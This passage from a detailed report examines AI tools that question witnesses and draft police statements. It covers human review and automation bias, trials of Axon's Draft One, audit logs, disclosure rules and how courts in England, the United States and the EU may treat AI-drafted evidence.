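| Approving each question | Leading questions, double questions, questions asked too early | Mistakes made later, in the transcript or the statement |
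| Watching the interview | A missed topic, a missing caution, a witness in distress | A question the witness has already heard |
| Checking the record | Misheard words, wrong speakers, invented or missing details | The effect of a question on the witness's memory |

Having an officer approve every question gives the most control, but an interview with 25 questions then has 25 pauses. The officer must also follow the account closely enough to know, for example, whether the witness has mentioned a bottle. An officer who does that might as well ask the questions and use the software to suggest them.

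Watching takes less effort, and one person may be able to watch several interviews at once, though not closely. Software can alert the watcher to trouble, as Bobbi does for Thames Valley Police, but then the watcher sees only the conversations the software flags.

If an agent asks a bystander which hand a bottle was in when there was no bottle, deleting the bottle from the statement later won't remove it from the bystander's memory. Deleting the question as well would make things worse, because it would remove the evidence that the agent introduced the bottle. The reviewer should keep the exchange and flag the answer. If the agent missed a topic, an officer can phone the witness to ask about it, although the witness may remember less by then.

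### How many errors remain

Checking the record can still remove many errors. The number left over is:

errors remaining = errors produced × share the reviewer misses

The earlier example assumed a 60-sentence statement with a 0.5% chance of a material error in each sentence. At that rate, 1,000 statements would contain an average of 300 errors. If reviewers catch 80% of them, 60 remain.

Nobody seems to have measured how many errors officers catch in witness statements. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of about 88%. An assumption of 80% is therefore plausible. But a sergeant reading another officer's paperwork can't rely on memory of the interview, as a doctor can when correcting notes of their own consultation.

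A second reviewer who caught 80% of the 60 remaining errors would reduce them to 12. A sergeant who sees only the finished text will probably do much worse, because the text doesn't show what the witness actually said. If the sergeant catches 10%, 54 errors remain.

A police force can estimate what share of errors its officers miss by planting errors in drafts and counting how many they correct. Axon's report-writing tool, Draft One, already plants some. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that these don't resemble the errors AI tends to make, so officers may find them more easily than real ones.

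### A frog and a knife

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, received an AI-generated report claiming that an officer had turned into a frog. The software had treated the soundtrack of the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background, as part of the incident. FOX 13 News' original report, *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, says the department was testing two drafting tools, Code Four and Draft One, but doesn't say outright which one made the error. Someone noticed the mistake before the report went any further. A sergeant told the station that this was how the department learned the importance of correcting these drafts.

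The frog error is so obvious that catching it shows very little about how well officers check drafts. An error would be harder to notice if the bystander outside the pub said "the other man was shoving him first" and the draft said "the other man was shoving him back". Only one word would be different and the sentence would still make sense, but the suspect would appear to have started the fight.

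In a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University project described by the Federation of American Scientists, researchers gave an AI tool notes saying that an assault victim was not taken to a medical facility. The tool wrote that the victim had refused to go. The researchers also asked experienced police officers to correct reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI drafts and knew that no real case depended on the result, so officers might do better at work. The published account does not include the share of errors they missed.

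The overall share of errors caught can be misleading. Suppose a set of statements contains 300 errors, of which 200 are obvious and 100 are plausible. If reviewers catch all the obvious errors but only 40 of the plausible ones, they catch 80% overall, and the 60 they miss are all plausible.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes errors of commission, where people accept something false, from errors of omission, where they fail to notice a problem the machine missed. An officer who leaves an invented bottle in the statement makes an error of commission, and one who doesn't notice that the shoving is missing makes an error of omission. *For the record* suggests that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what isn't there.

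Fluent writing makes both kinds of error harder to notice. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) calls the feeling that well-written text must be accurate the "Illusion of Fluency". The article is conceptual, but the idea is plausible. A muddled sentence by a human writer is often a sign that the writer was unsure of the facts, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it has the facts wrong.

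In a follow-up to their earlier trial of Draft One, Adams et al. asked 92 police supervisors to assess 80 reports without telling them which ones involved AI. The supervisors averaged almost 22 years of experience approving reports, but were no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted ones. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate. According to the civil liberties group ACLU, which quotes Adams's summary, the difference was like moving a report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Yet the supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group.

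These supervisors rejected almost four out of five reports, so they were not careless. They seem to have sensed a problem with accuracy without acting on it. But the evidence is limited because only 20 of the reports were AI-assisted, the accuracy result was barely statistically significant, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in approval rates.

Time pressure also reduces scrutiny. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* warns that people reviewing AI output in medicine tend to trust it too much and perform worse under the pressure of real work. A police officer with three statements to finish before a shift ends faces similar pressure.

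A low error rate can also make reviewers less careful. At 0.3 errors per statement, about three quarters of statements contain none, so an officer who checks thoroughly usually finds nothing. Suppose officers catch 80% of the errors, which leaves 60 per 1,000 statements. If a new version of the software makes a third as many errors, but officers have come to trust it and catch only 40% of them, 60 per 1,000 statements still remain.

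Lijo (2026) models this argument mathematically in *Counting the Bandages*. In the model, finding an error in a draft that has one takes five minutes on average, and missing it leads to ten hours of extra work. A reviewer who correctly weighs checking time against later work checks for longer when errors are more common. If about a quarter of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is about 17 minutes, and roughly 8 drafts in 1,000 still go out with an error. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are stops after less than 6 minutes and misses errors in about 85 drafts in 1,000. If the software improves and the reviewer knows it, the reviewer spends less time checking and misses the same number of errors, until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile.

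Lijo tested AI reviewers on short financial briefs containing nine figures each. When told that the writer's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewers checked seven fewer figures and let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. The result matters to any police force that plans to have a second model check the first, but it doesn't show how human reviewers behave.

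Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They finished faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much or had little reason to check carefully.

Reviewers do better when they have something to compare the draft with. Before Oklahoma City police started using Draft One, officers compared the AI reports with their own, which helped them see what the AI had left out. About half the AI reports needed no changes, and officers had to add missing information to the rest. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the Draft One research, recommends an easier version of this, in which the officer first makes notes or an outline, has the model turn them into prose, and then edits every sentence. Adams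 also expects officers to remember an incident better if they have written about it than if they have only reviewed a draft, which would help when they testify.

### When the witness checks the statement

The witness, who checks the statement before signing it, is often the only other person who knows what happened.

Reading a statement back to a witness works well for facts they know independently of the text. The bystander can say that the shoving came first, that the jacket was green, or that they never claimed to have a clear view. They are less likely to notice that "attempting to strangle" describes a different offence from putting hands around someone's neck, and they may not realise that an omitted detail matters. If the agent's questions have already given them a false memory of a bottle, the bottle in the statement will seem correct.

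Even a witness who could find the errors may not look for them. Suppose the bystander is still at the police station at one in the morning. A 1,000-word statement takes about seven minutes to read aloud, and every correction keeps them there longer. They may want to leave before anyone sees them if they fear the man they are accusing, or be reluctant to contradict an official-looking document if they fear the police. AI-written statements can also be harder to read, as the Open University found in Hertfordshire. A signature in these conditions shows that the witness accepted the text but is weak evidence that they checked it.

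Officers can make this check more useful by reading a few sentences at a time, asking the witness to find mistakes, and offering another look the next day. For the most important points, an officer could ask the witness to describe the events again before showing them the draft, and then compare the two. The officer should explain why they are asking again, so that the witness doesn't assume the first answer was wrong. No experiment seems to have compared these methods using AI-written statements and real witnesses.

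### The trial of Draft One

Careful checking takes time, and police forces usually buy drafting tools to save it. When Axon launched Draft One in 2024, its publicity quoted an officer who said that colleagues using it spent 82% less time writing reports. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reported the first randomised test of that claim.

The trial took place at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. Officers in the AI group watched a 17-minute training video, which repeatedly stressed the need to check the drafts. The researchers used computer records to measure how long each of 755 reports took, from when an officer opened it to when they submitted it for review.

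In the main analysis, reports in the AI group took about 30 minutes less on average, but the difference was far from statistically significant. A few reports took extremely long, which made the estimate imprecise: the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more. When the longest 5% were excluded, the typical report took 47 minutes. The AI group was then about 3 minutes slower, and the plausible range was from 4 minutes faster to 10 minutes slower. A further analysis of 6,084 reports from a full year also found no significant effect. The trial can't rule out a small saving, but its results are incompatible with a saving close to 82% of the total time.

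The reason is less certain. Techdirt attributes the result to time spent editing, and quotes Matthew Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant and one of the researchers, as saying that it "was just easier to type the report themselves". But the trial didn't measure editing time separately. Adams and colleagues suggest two other explanations: officers already used templates for common incidents, and much of the work is entering data about people and property, which Draft One didn't do.

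About half the officers in the AI group thought the tool had saved them time. In the podcast from RTI International, Adams says the data show they were wrong. The trial can't establish that, because an average effect near zero could mean either that nobody saved time or that some officers saved time and others lost it. As Lijo points out, a study in which each task is done only once, either with AI or without it, can't show which tasks the AI sped up. Adams is still right that police chiefs should measure the time rather than ask officers about it.

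Later results on time savings vary. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, said reports took an average of 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 minutes without it, according to KQED. If officers mainly used the tool for simple incidents, those reports would have been quicker to write anyway. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave up Draft One after a three-month trial because it didn't save significant time. Their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts took up some of the time saved, the digital rights group EFF reported. In Hertfordshire, the work took longer with a different tool.

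The Manchester trial took place at a single department and tested a 2024 product that used GPT-4. Reports drafted by newer models probably need less correction. The trial also didn't measure how many errors remained in the reports, so it can't show whether the officers' editing was worth the time.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Some people argue that careful review defeats the purpose of an AI drafter because it uses up the time saved. Whether that is true depends on how thorough the review has to be. In Lijo's model, each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the one before. With the same average of five minutes to find an error, and 300 errors in 1,000 statements, the results would be:

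| Share of errors caught | Checking time per statement | Errors remaining per 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 minutes | 60 |
| 90% | 12 minutes | 30 |
| 95% | 15 minutes | 15 |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 3 |

Suppose an officer needs 45 minutes to write a statement and the software produces a draft in 3. If checking the draft takes 23 minutes, the officer still saves 19. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer can recognise every error. To discover that the draft says "back" where the speaker said "first", the reviewer has to listen to the recording. If the interview lasted 40 minutes and the officer has to hear all of it, the saving falls to 2 minutes.

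Links from each sentence to the recording would make checking faster. The officer could listen to the passages about who started the fight, what the suspect had in his hands and how the witness recognised him, without replaying the rest. Links would help less with omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. To find those, the officer would also need notes or a list of the points to prove.

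Reducing the checking can add more work than it saves. Lijo calculates that a tool that saves 18 minutes per task, but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, is worthwhile only if each error takes less than ten hours to correct. A material error that leads to a wrongful charge could easily take more than that in police, lawyers' and court time, even before counting the harm to the defendant. A force that finds no time saving after proper checking may still have reasons to use a drafter, such as helping officers who find writing difficult.

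### Decisions that must stay with people

Human review also fails if the person responsible for a decision hands it to the software. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against police in England and Wales, is looking into whether a senior detective at Derbyshire Constabulary did this. The detective allegedly used Microsoft's Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and allegedly entered sensitive case information into it.

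According to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), the force had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, but had barred officers from entering operational, sensitive or personal data. The force referred the detective to the IOPC in June 2026 after an internal review, and the investigation began in August. As of 23 October 2026, the detective had received a gross misconduct notice, but there was no finding. If the allegations are true, the force's written conditions did not prevent the misuse.

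Another Derbyshire officer is under a separate criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* reports that prosecutors were contacting defence teams and courts about cases it might affect. It also reports that several forces had been told to stop drafting court statements with AI because of concerns about reliability.

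In China, a group including the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court has proposed software limits on what judges can delegate to AI agents. The group's guidelines, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), reserve all substantive decisions on evidence, facts, law and outcomes for judges. Meng and Liu warn that judges may delegate too much because it is convenient or because they misunderstand what an agent can do. The software should therefore refuse requests for a "one-click" conclusion and must not recommend a judgment. In a task with several steps, it must stop at every key decision until a person confirms. If an agent behaves abnormally, for example by returning a low-confidence answer, the software should pause the whole chain of tasks and call in a person.

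The guidelines, published in May 2026, are a reference for courts and developers and don't specifically discuss questioning witnesses. They seem to allow a tool that suggests questions to a judge, who then decides whether to ask them. It is less clear whether they allow an agent to question a witness by itself. When the agent marks self-defence as covered and moves on, it has in effect judged the answer sufficient without anyone confirming that judgment.

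Even when confirmation is compulsory, a judge or officer can click "confirm" without reading anything. Software could require them to give a reason or to select the passage in the recording that supports the decision. People would find this tedious, and some would write the same reason every time, but a supervisor could at least see the repetition.

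## Logs, disclosure and the admission of answers in court

Some errors will get past the officer, the supervisor and the witness. The defence then has to find them, and a court has to decide how much weight to give the answers. Both need an audit trail as well as the finished statement. This is a stored record from which they can reconstruct the interview and how the statement was written.

### What an audit trail has to contain

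Suppose the bystander's signed statement says that the man outside the pub had a bottle, but at trial the bystander denies seeing one. The defence needs to find out why the statement mentions a bottle.

| Stored item | What it lets the defence test |
|---|---|
| Original audio of both voices | Whether the witness said "did" or "didn't", and how hesitantly |
| Exact questions, as the witness heard them | Whether the agent mentioned a bottle first |
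| Instructions to the model | Whether they told it to look for a weapon, or left out self-defence |
| Case material supplied | Whether the bottle came from another witness's statement |
| Model version and settings | Whether this version had a known fault, and whether an expert can test the same one |
| Every draft | At which step the bottle appeared |
| Every human edit, with the editor's name | Whether an officer added the bottle or removed the witness's doubt |
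| Times | Whether the agent interrupted, and whether the officer checked the draft for twenty minutes or twenty seconds |

The system has to store the case material the agent had at each turn, because the agent may receive some of it late or work from a summary of earlier answers. A copy of the file saved only at the end would not show when material arrived or whether the agent was working from a summary.

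The log also has to be protected against later changes. A common method is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes, and store it separately. If a hash computed later matches the stored one, the log is the same one the system saved, though the system may not have saved everything.

Much of this material may be on the supplier's servers, and the supplier may regard its instructions to the model as a trade secret. A police force that hasn't secured access in its contract could be unable to answer a defence request. For this reason, Calder and colleagues list lost tool versions and unrecorded prompts as risks.

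### Why running the model again is not enough

If the log is missing, giving the same model the same case may not reproduce the questions it asked, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. The Federation of American Scientists explains that developers include random elements to avoid repetitive and unnaturally formulaic text.

Suppose the bystander has just said "He hit him," and the model has three possible replies: "What happened next?" (60%), "Tell me more about that" (37%) and "What did he hit him with?" (3%). The last one suggests a weapon. If the agent asked it in the real interview, a single rerun has a 97% chance of producing one of the harmless replies instead. An expert would need 99 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the suggestive question at least once.

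Reproducing a whole interview is practically impossible. If each of 25 questions independently had a 60% chance of being the same in a rerun, the chance of all 25 matching would be 0.6²⁵, or about three in a million. Developers can turn off the model's deliberate randomness, but small rounding differences on the supplier's computers can still change a word, and the supplier may have retired that version of the model before the trial. The witness's original state can't be recreated either, because the first interview may have changed their memory.

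Only the log can show what the agent actually asked, but reruns can show how prone it is to suggest something, such as a weapon, to the person being questioned. To measure this, an expert can restore the exact state before a disputed question, generate 1,000 replies and calculate the share that mention a weapon.

### The problem of drafts

In England and Wales, the code of practice on disclosure already requires police to keep drafts of a witness statement if their content differs from the final version. It also lists a witness's previous accounts among the material that prosecutors should normally disclose. Neither rule was written with AI in mind, but an AI draft that says the suspect held a bottle clearly differs in content from a final version that doesn't mention one.

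A barrister can then ask the bystander, "You told the police there was a bottle, and later you changed your mind, didn't you?" The bystander may never have mentioned a bottle, and may not have seen the draft. If police kept the audio, the prosecution can quickly settle what the bystander said by playing it. If they kept only the draft, the jury learns that an earlier version mentioned a bottle but not who added that detail. Keeping drafts without the recording may therefore be worse for an honest witness than keeping neither, though it helps the defence.

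Officers face the same risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists, prosecutors in King County, Washington, described an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who swears that such a report is accurate will be proved wrong in court, and defence lawyers can raise the mistake for years whenever that officer testifies. The county's prosecutors barred all AI-drafted reports in 2024 (Axios, *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy*, 2025).

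Keeping everything also adds work. If a case has ten witnesses and the software produces three documents from each interview, each in three versions, the file contains 90 documents. Reading them at four minutes each would take the disclosure officer six hours. Software that highlights the differences between versions would shorten this considerably, but someone would still have to judge whether a difference matters.

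When Axon launched Draft One in 2024, the first draft disappeared once the officer had copied the text into the report and closed the window. EFF reported in 2025 that an Axon product manager had called this deliberate, because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

If the software's first draft isn't kept, nobody can tell which parts of the report the officer wrote, which they merely accepted, and which errors they caught. Keeping the draft may seem unfair, since nobody keeps the sentences an officer types and deletes. But the officer can explain in court why they wrote a sentence they later deleted, which software can't do.

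### Disclosure rules in Utah, California and Arizona

Utah and California have passed laws on AI-assisted police reports. Utah's SB 180 took effect in May 2025, and California's SB 524, which goes further, took effect in January 2026. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) tells staff that SB 524 requires a disclosure statement, the author's signature and the retention of certain records.

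| Requirement | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI helped to write the report | Yes | Yes, naming the program |
| Confirmation by the author | Certifies having checked it for accuracy | Signs that they reviewed it and the facts are true |
| First AI draft | No duty to keep it | Kept for as long as the report |
| Who used the AI, and which recordings it drew on | No duty to record | Recorded and kept for as long as the report |
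| Instructions, model version and later edits | No duty to record | No duty to record |

A tool that deletes its first draft therefore can't meet California's requirements. Under California law, an AI draft is also not the officer's statement, which deals with part of the cross-examination problem. This protects the officer, but not a witness whose account the software got wrong. Both laws are mainly about officers' reports, so it is less clear how they apply to an agent that questions a witness and writes up the answers.

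An Arizona case shows that a judge may learn little from a notice that AI helped to write a police report. In late October 2026, a state trooper arrested a man on suspicion of drink-driving at about 100 miles per hour. The trooper reported a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The report ended with a note that Truleo's AI had helped to generate it and that the facts came solely from the officer. Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, wrote that he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had authored the allegations (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). He found that he could not determine probable cause, the threshold for holding a suspect, and released the man. The case could still go ahead, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect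 released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

On 10 November, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which prosecutes crimes there, emailed police agencies about these disclosures. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported that a Phoenix television station had obtained the email. In it, the office admitted that prosecutors didn't yet know exactly what judges wanted, and offered wording that officers could use. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) quotes this wording. Officers could state that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, that it did not establish facts, determine probable cause or reach conclusions, and that the officer keeps full responsibility.

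The second case began two days later, when police in Gilbert arrested a woman after a family dispute. The officer had drafted the report with Draft One and disclosed this, apparently without the new wording. Fenzel found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the report limited weight, because it included little information about how much AI had contributed. He rejected the most serious charge, aggravated assault, mainly because the narrative described no specific threat and no movement towards the alleged victim. He would probably have rejected that charge even if the report had been typed by hand.

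The prosecutors' template may not solve Fenzel's problem. If every officer pastes in the same paragraph, readers can't tell from it how AI shaped a particular report. The claim that Draft One only helped with grammar and organisation could also be false, because Draft One selects which facts to include. An officer who signs that claim could be challenged in cross-examination. A link to the first draft and the edits would be much more informative.

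Fenzel's approach has a drawback too, since it penalises officers who are honest about using AI, while those who paste text from ChatGPT without saying so escape scrutiny. The two rulings are also early, come from one commissioner and don't bind other courts. But they show that disclosing AI use without supporting records can weaken a case instead of protecting it.

### Excluding answers in England and Wales

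Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows a court to exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the police obtained the evidence. The section doesn't depend on the technology used, so Parliament wouldn't need to amend it to cover a questioning agent. No reported decision seems to have applied it to one.

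Before excluding a suspect's answers, courts generally look for significant and substantial breaches of the rules. An agent's failure to caution a driver before questioning would plausibly qualify, but one clumsy question probably wouldn't. Confessions must also pass the stricter test in section 76, which concerns oppression and unreliability. If the defence raises either, the court must exclude the confession, even if it is true, unless the prosecution disproves the defence's claim beyond reasonable doubt.

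Courts seldom exclude a witness's evidence altogether because the questions were leading. When police have broken the guidance in a recorded interview with a child, the Court of Appeal has asked whether a reasonable jury could still be sure that the child's account is credible and accurate. A judge may cut the affected passage or warn the jury about it, but both remedies require a record of what the AI agent asked.

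Section 78 covers only evidence the prosecution wants to use, so it can't stop the defence from using a faulty draft against a truthful witness. Its protection is also limited in the magistrates' court, because the people who exclude the evidence also decide the verdict. Calder and colleagues point out that magistrates must disregard what they have ruled inadmissible, but may still be influenced by having seen it.

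Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 fits AI summaries more closely. When a machine makes a statement of fact using information from a person, the statement is not admissible as evidence of that fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate. An unsigned summary of the bystander's phone call therefore can't by itself prove that there was a bottle. Once the bystander signs the summary, the law treats it as the bystander's own statement, and section 129 no longer excludes it. The signature therefore matters a great deal, even though a tired witness may have signed without reading carefully.

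#### The review of computer evidence

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The party relying on a computer record used to have to show that the computer was working, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999. The Post Office then prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters using figures from its faulty Horizon accounting system, and the defendants could rarely get the information they needed to challenge it.

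In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The call closed that April, and no replacement for the presumption seems to have become law. The ministry proposed focusing on evidence that software generates and leaving out material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs.

AI-drafted statements don't fit easily into this scheme because software generates the wording but the prosecution presents it as a person's evidence. A reform aimed at computer output could therefore miss them. The presumption that a computer was working properly is also a poor test of a language model's reliability. Horizon produced false figures because it had faults, but a language model can falsely state that a witness had a clear view of the fight even when every part of the system works as designed. A better test would be whether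 this kind of system is accurate enough at the task and whether the recording supports the particular sentence.

### Excluding answers in the United States

American courts could exclude or discount the answers in several ways, but most of the rules concern people.

| Route | What it can exclude | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | A suspect's coerced confession | Settled constitutional rule, apparently untested on an AI interrogator |
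| Hearsay | Statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert | In force, but it defines a statement as a person's |
| Confrontation | Accounts given for a prosecution by a witness the defendant can't cross-examine | In force, with courts divided on how it applies to experts |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Unreliable AI output that amounts to expert opinion | Not adopted, with no date for adoption |

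Under the voluntariness rule, the prosecution has to show that a confession was probably voluntary, and the defence has to point to coercive conduct by the police. An agent that repeats an accusation for six hours would presumably count as police coercion, since the police chose to use it. Whether invented evidence would count is less clear, because American courts usually allow police to lie to suspects. But in *State v. Cayward* (1989), a Florida appeals court excluded a confession after police showed the suspect fabricated laboratory reports. The court distinguished telling a lie from fabricating a document. A court could therefore treat a written forensic report hallucinated by a model as a fabricated document, even though nobody meant to deceive the suspect.

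#### Hearsay and confrontation

The hearsay rule normally stops an officer from telling the jury what the bystander said as proof that it is true, so the bystander has to testify. Lawyers can still use the signed statement to show that the bystander once said something different from their testimony.

That use may now be more powerful. Federal courts have generally accepted an earlier inconsistent statement as proof of the facts only if the witness made it under oath, for example at a previous hearing. An amendment to Rule 801(d)(1)(A) removes the oath requirement. In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) expected it to take effect on 1 December 2026, pending final approval. A prosecutor could then offer the bystander's signed AI-drafted statement as proof of the bottle, even though the bystander denies it in court. The rule applies only in federal courts, while most assault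 cases go to state courts, some of which already accept unsworn statements as proof.

The Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. If the bystander gave an account to help build a case and doesn't testify, the prosecution generally can't use the account unless the bystander is unavailable and the defence had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. Statements made mainly to get help in an emergency are an exception, but a call that begins as a plea for help may turn into an interview. The times in the log would help a judge decide when that happened.

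An expert can't avoid this rule by repeating someone else's account. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert may not tell the jury what an absent analyst reported, even as the basis for the expert's own opinion. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, notes that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such a report without disclosing it, and that most don't allow it. A technician who explained an agent's transcript of an absent witness would probably face the same objection.

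#### Proposed Rule 707

An expert witness in a federal court must use reliable methods and apply them reliably. That requirement doesn't clearly apply when an officer with no technical knowledge runs an AI tool and reads out the result. The proposed Rule 707 would extend the requirement to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony.

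The public could comment on the first version of the rule from August 2025 to February 2026. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, rejected the criticism that the rule would invite AI evidence without experts, arguing that the present rules already allow it, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Many others thought the term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad, and some saw no problem that needed solving yet.

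The committee responded with a narrower draft that applies to "artificial intelligence" and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation studies, and the other side would have to receive notice before trial. Under the explanatory note, courts would examine which records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. That would give suppliers a good reason to keep a full audit trail.

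The committee decided in May 2026 not to propose the draft for another round of comment, and the Standing Committee above it took no action in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is needed at all, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

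Even if adopted, Rule 707 would not cover most of what a questioning agent does, because asking "What happened next?" or writing down that a man wore a green jacket is not giving an expert opinion. The rule would more plausibly apply if the system rated the witness as deceptive. Translation is a borderline case, because federal rules require a human interpreter to be qualified.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

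The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. In law enforcement, these are systems intended to:

- assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- serve as polygraphs or similar tools
- evaluate the reliability of evidence
- assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, or assess their personality or past criminal behaviour
- profile people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crime

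The Act's high-risk list doesn't mention questioning. An agent that only asks a bystander what happened and records the answers is probably not high-risk. One that also scores how credible the bystander sounds almost certainly is, because it evaluates the reliability of evidence. A question suggester that flags contradictions between two statements is harder to classify. Its supplier could say that it only prepares material for an officer to judge, and the Act exempts some narrow and preparatory tasks as long as the system doesn't profile people. A defence lawyer could reply that pointing out a contradiction is how one tests evidence. The list has a separate entry for systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, which could cover a tool that prompts a judge to question a witness about an inconsistency.

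Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must automatically log events throughout its life. Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. Six months is too short for many criminal cases, which can take more than a year to reach trial, so national rules on evidence need to require longer retention. The Act also doesn't clearly require the log to contain every question, draft and edit.

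As the user, the police force must assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. These rules do not require a person to approve each question.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed here. Public authorities that already have such systems by then get until August 2030. Since August 2026, whatever the system's risk category, people must also be told they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious. The Act exempts systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, but not those the public uses to report one. A crime-reporting chatbot in the EU therefore has to identify itself as AI, while an agent that questions witnesses later might not have to, unless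 national law requires it.

### Who wrote the account, and who can answer for it

Suppose a bystander tells the agent, "He put his hands on his neck." The agent asks, "So he was strangling him?" and the bystander answers, "I suppose so." The drafting software then writes, "He attempted to strangle the victim," as the bystander's own words, and an officer approves the statement. There is a dispute about whose statement this is, because the agent was the first to describe the act as strangling.

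Police usually say that whoever signs a document is its author. The lawyer for Arizona's state police, defending the agency's use of Truleo, told ABC News that the trooper "remains the author of the report" and is responsible for it. Evidence law partly supports this view, because in England and the United States a document can count as a witness's own record if the witness checked or adopted it, even if someone else wrote it down. Treating the signer as the author also gives the defence somebody to question. But it works better for a trooper, who can compare the draft with the video, than for a frightened bystander who doesn't know that the word "strangle" can change the charge.

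In *Palermo v. United States* (1959), a case about which notes the defence could obtain to challenge a witness, the Supreme Court thought it grossly unfair to discredit a witness with statements that were really the product of an investigator's selection and interpretation. The same reasoning applies to an AI draft that the witness never approved. It would stop a lawyer from presenting the draft as something the witness had said, but it would not keep the draft from the defence if it helped to show that the software was unreliable.

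The closest comparison is with human interpreters, and courts disagree about whose statement an interpreter's translation is. Some attribute it to the original speaker, after considering who supplied the interpreter, how skilled the interpreter was and whether they had a reason to distort anything. In *United States v. Charles* (2013), however, a federal appeals court held that the English words were the interpreter's own statements and that the defendant had a right to cross-examine the interpreter. If a court applied that view to an AI translation, the defendant would have the same right but no human translator to cross-examine.

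Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes treating an AI system's statements as hearsay (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, although the officer generally couldn't repeat the same claim from a neighbour. Under his proposal, AI statements would be inadmissible unless an exception applied.

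The federal committee takes nearly the opposite view. Furman writes that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee prefers to test reliability, as courts do with experts. This reasoning is not entirely convincing, since courts exclude hearsay precisely because the person who made the statement isn't there to be questioned. But Bellin's proposal also has a difficulty, because some hearsay exceptions rest on human psychology and make no sense for software. One such exception assumes that a person who blurts something out in shock has no time to lie.

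*Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), by a former chair of the Florida Bar's business law section, argues that AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. That is reasonable for a program that measures the length of a phone call, but much less so for one that changes "hands on his neck" to "attempted to strangle", because the new wording adds an accusation.

A court can attribute different parts of the statement to different authors, treating the recorded answers as the witness's and any wording that appears only in the statement as unproven until the witness explains, without prompting, what they meant by it. The defence can question the bystander about what they saw, the officer about what they checked, and an engineer about how the system chooses its questions. None of them can say why the agent used the word "strangling" at that moment. Asking the model wouldn't help, because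 it would generate a new, plausible explanation rather than retrieve the reason for its original choice.

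## How such a system can be tested before and during use

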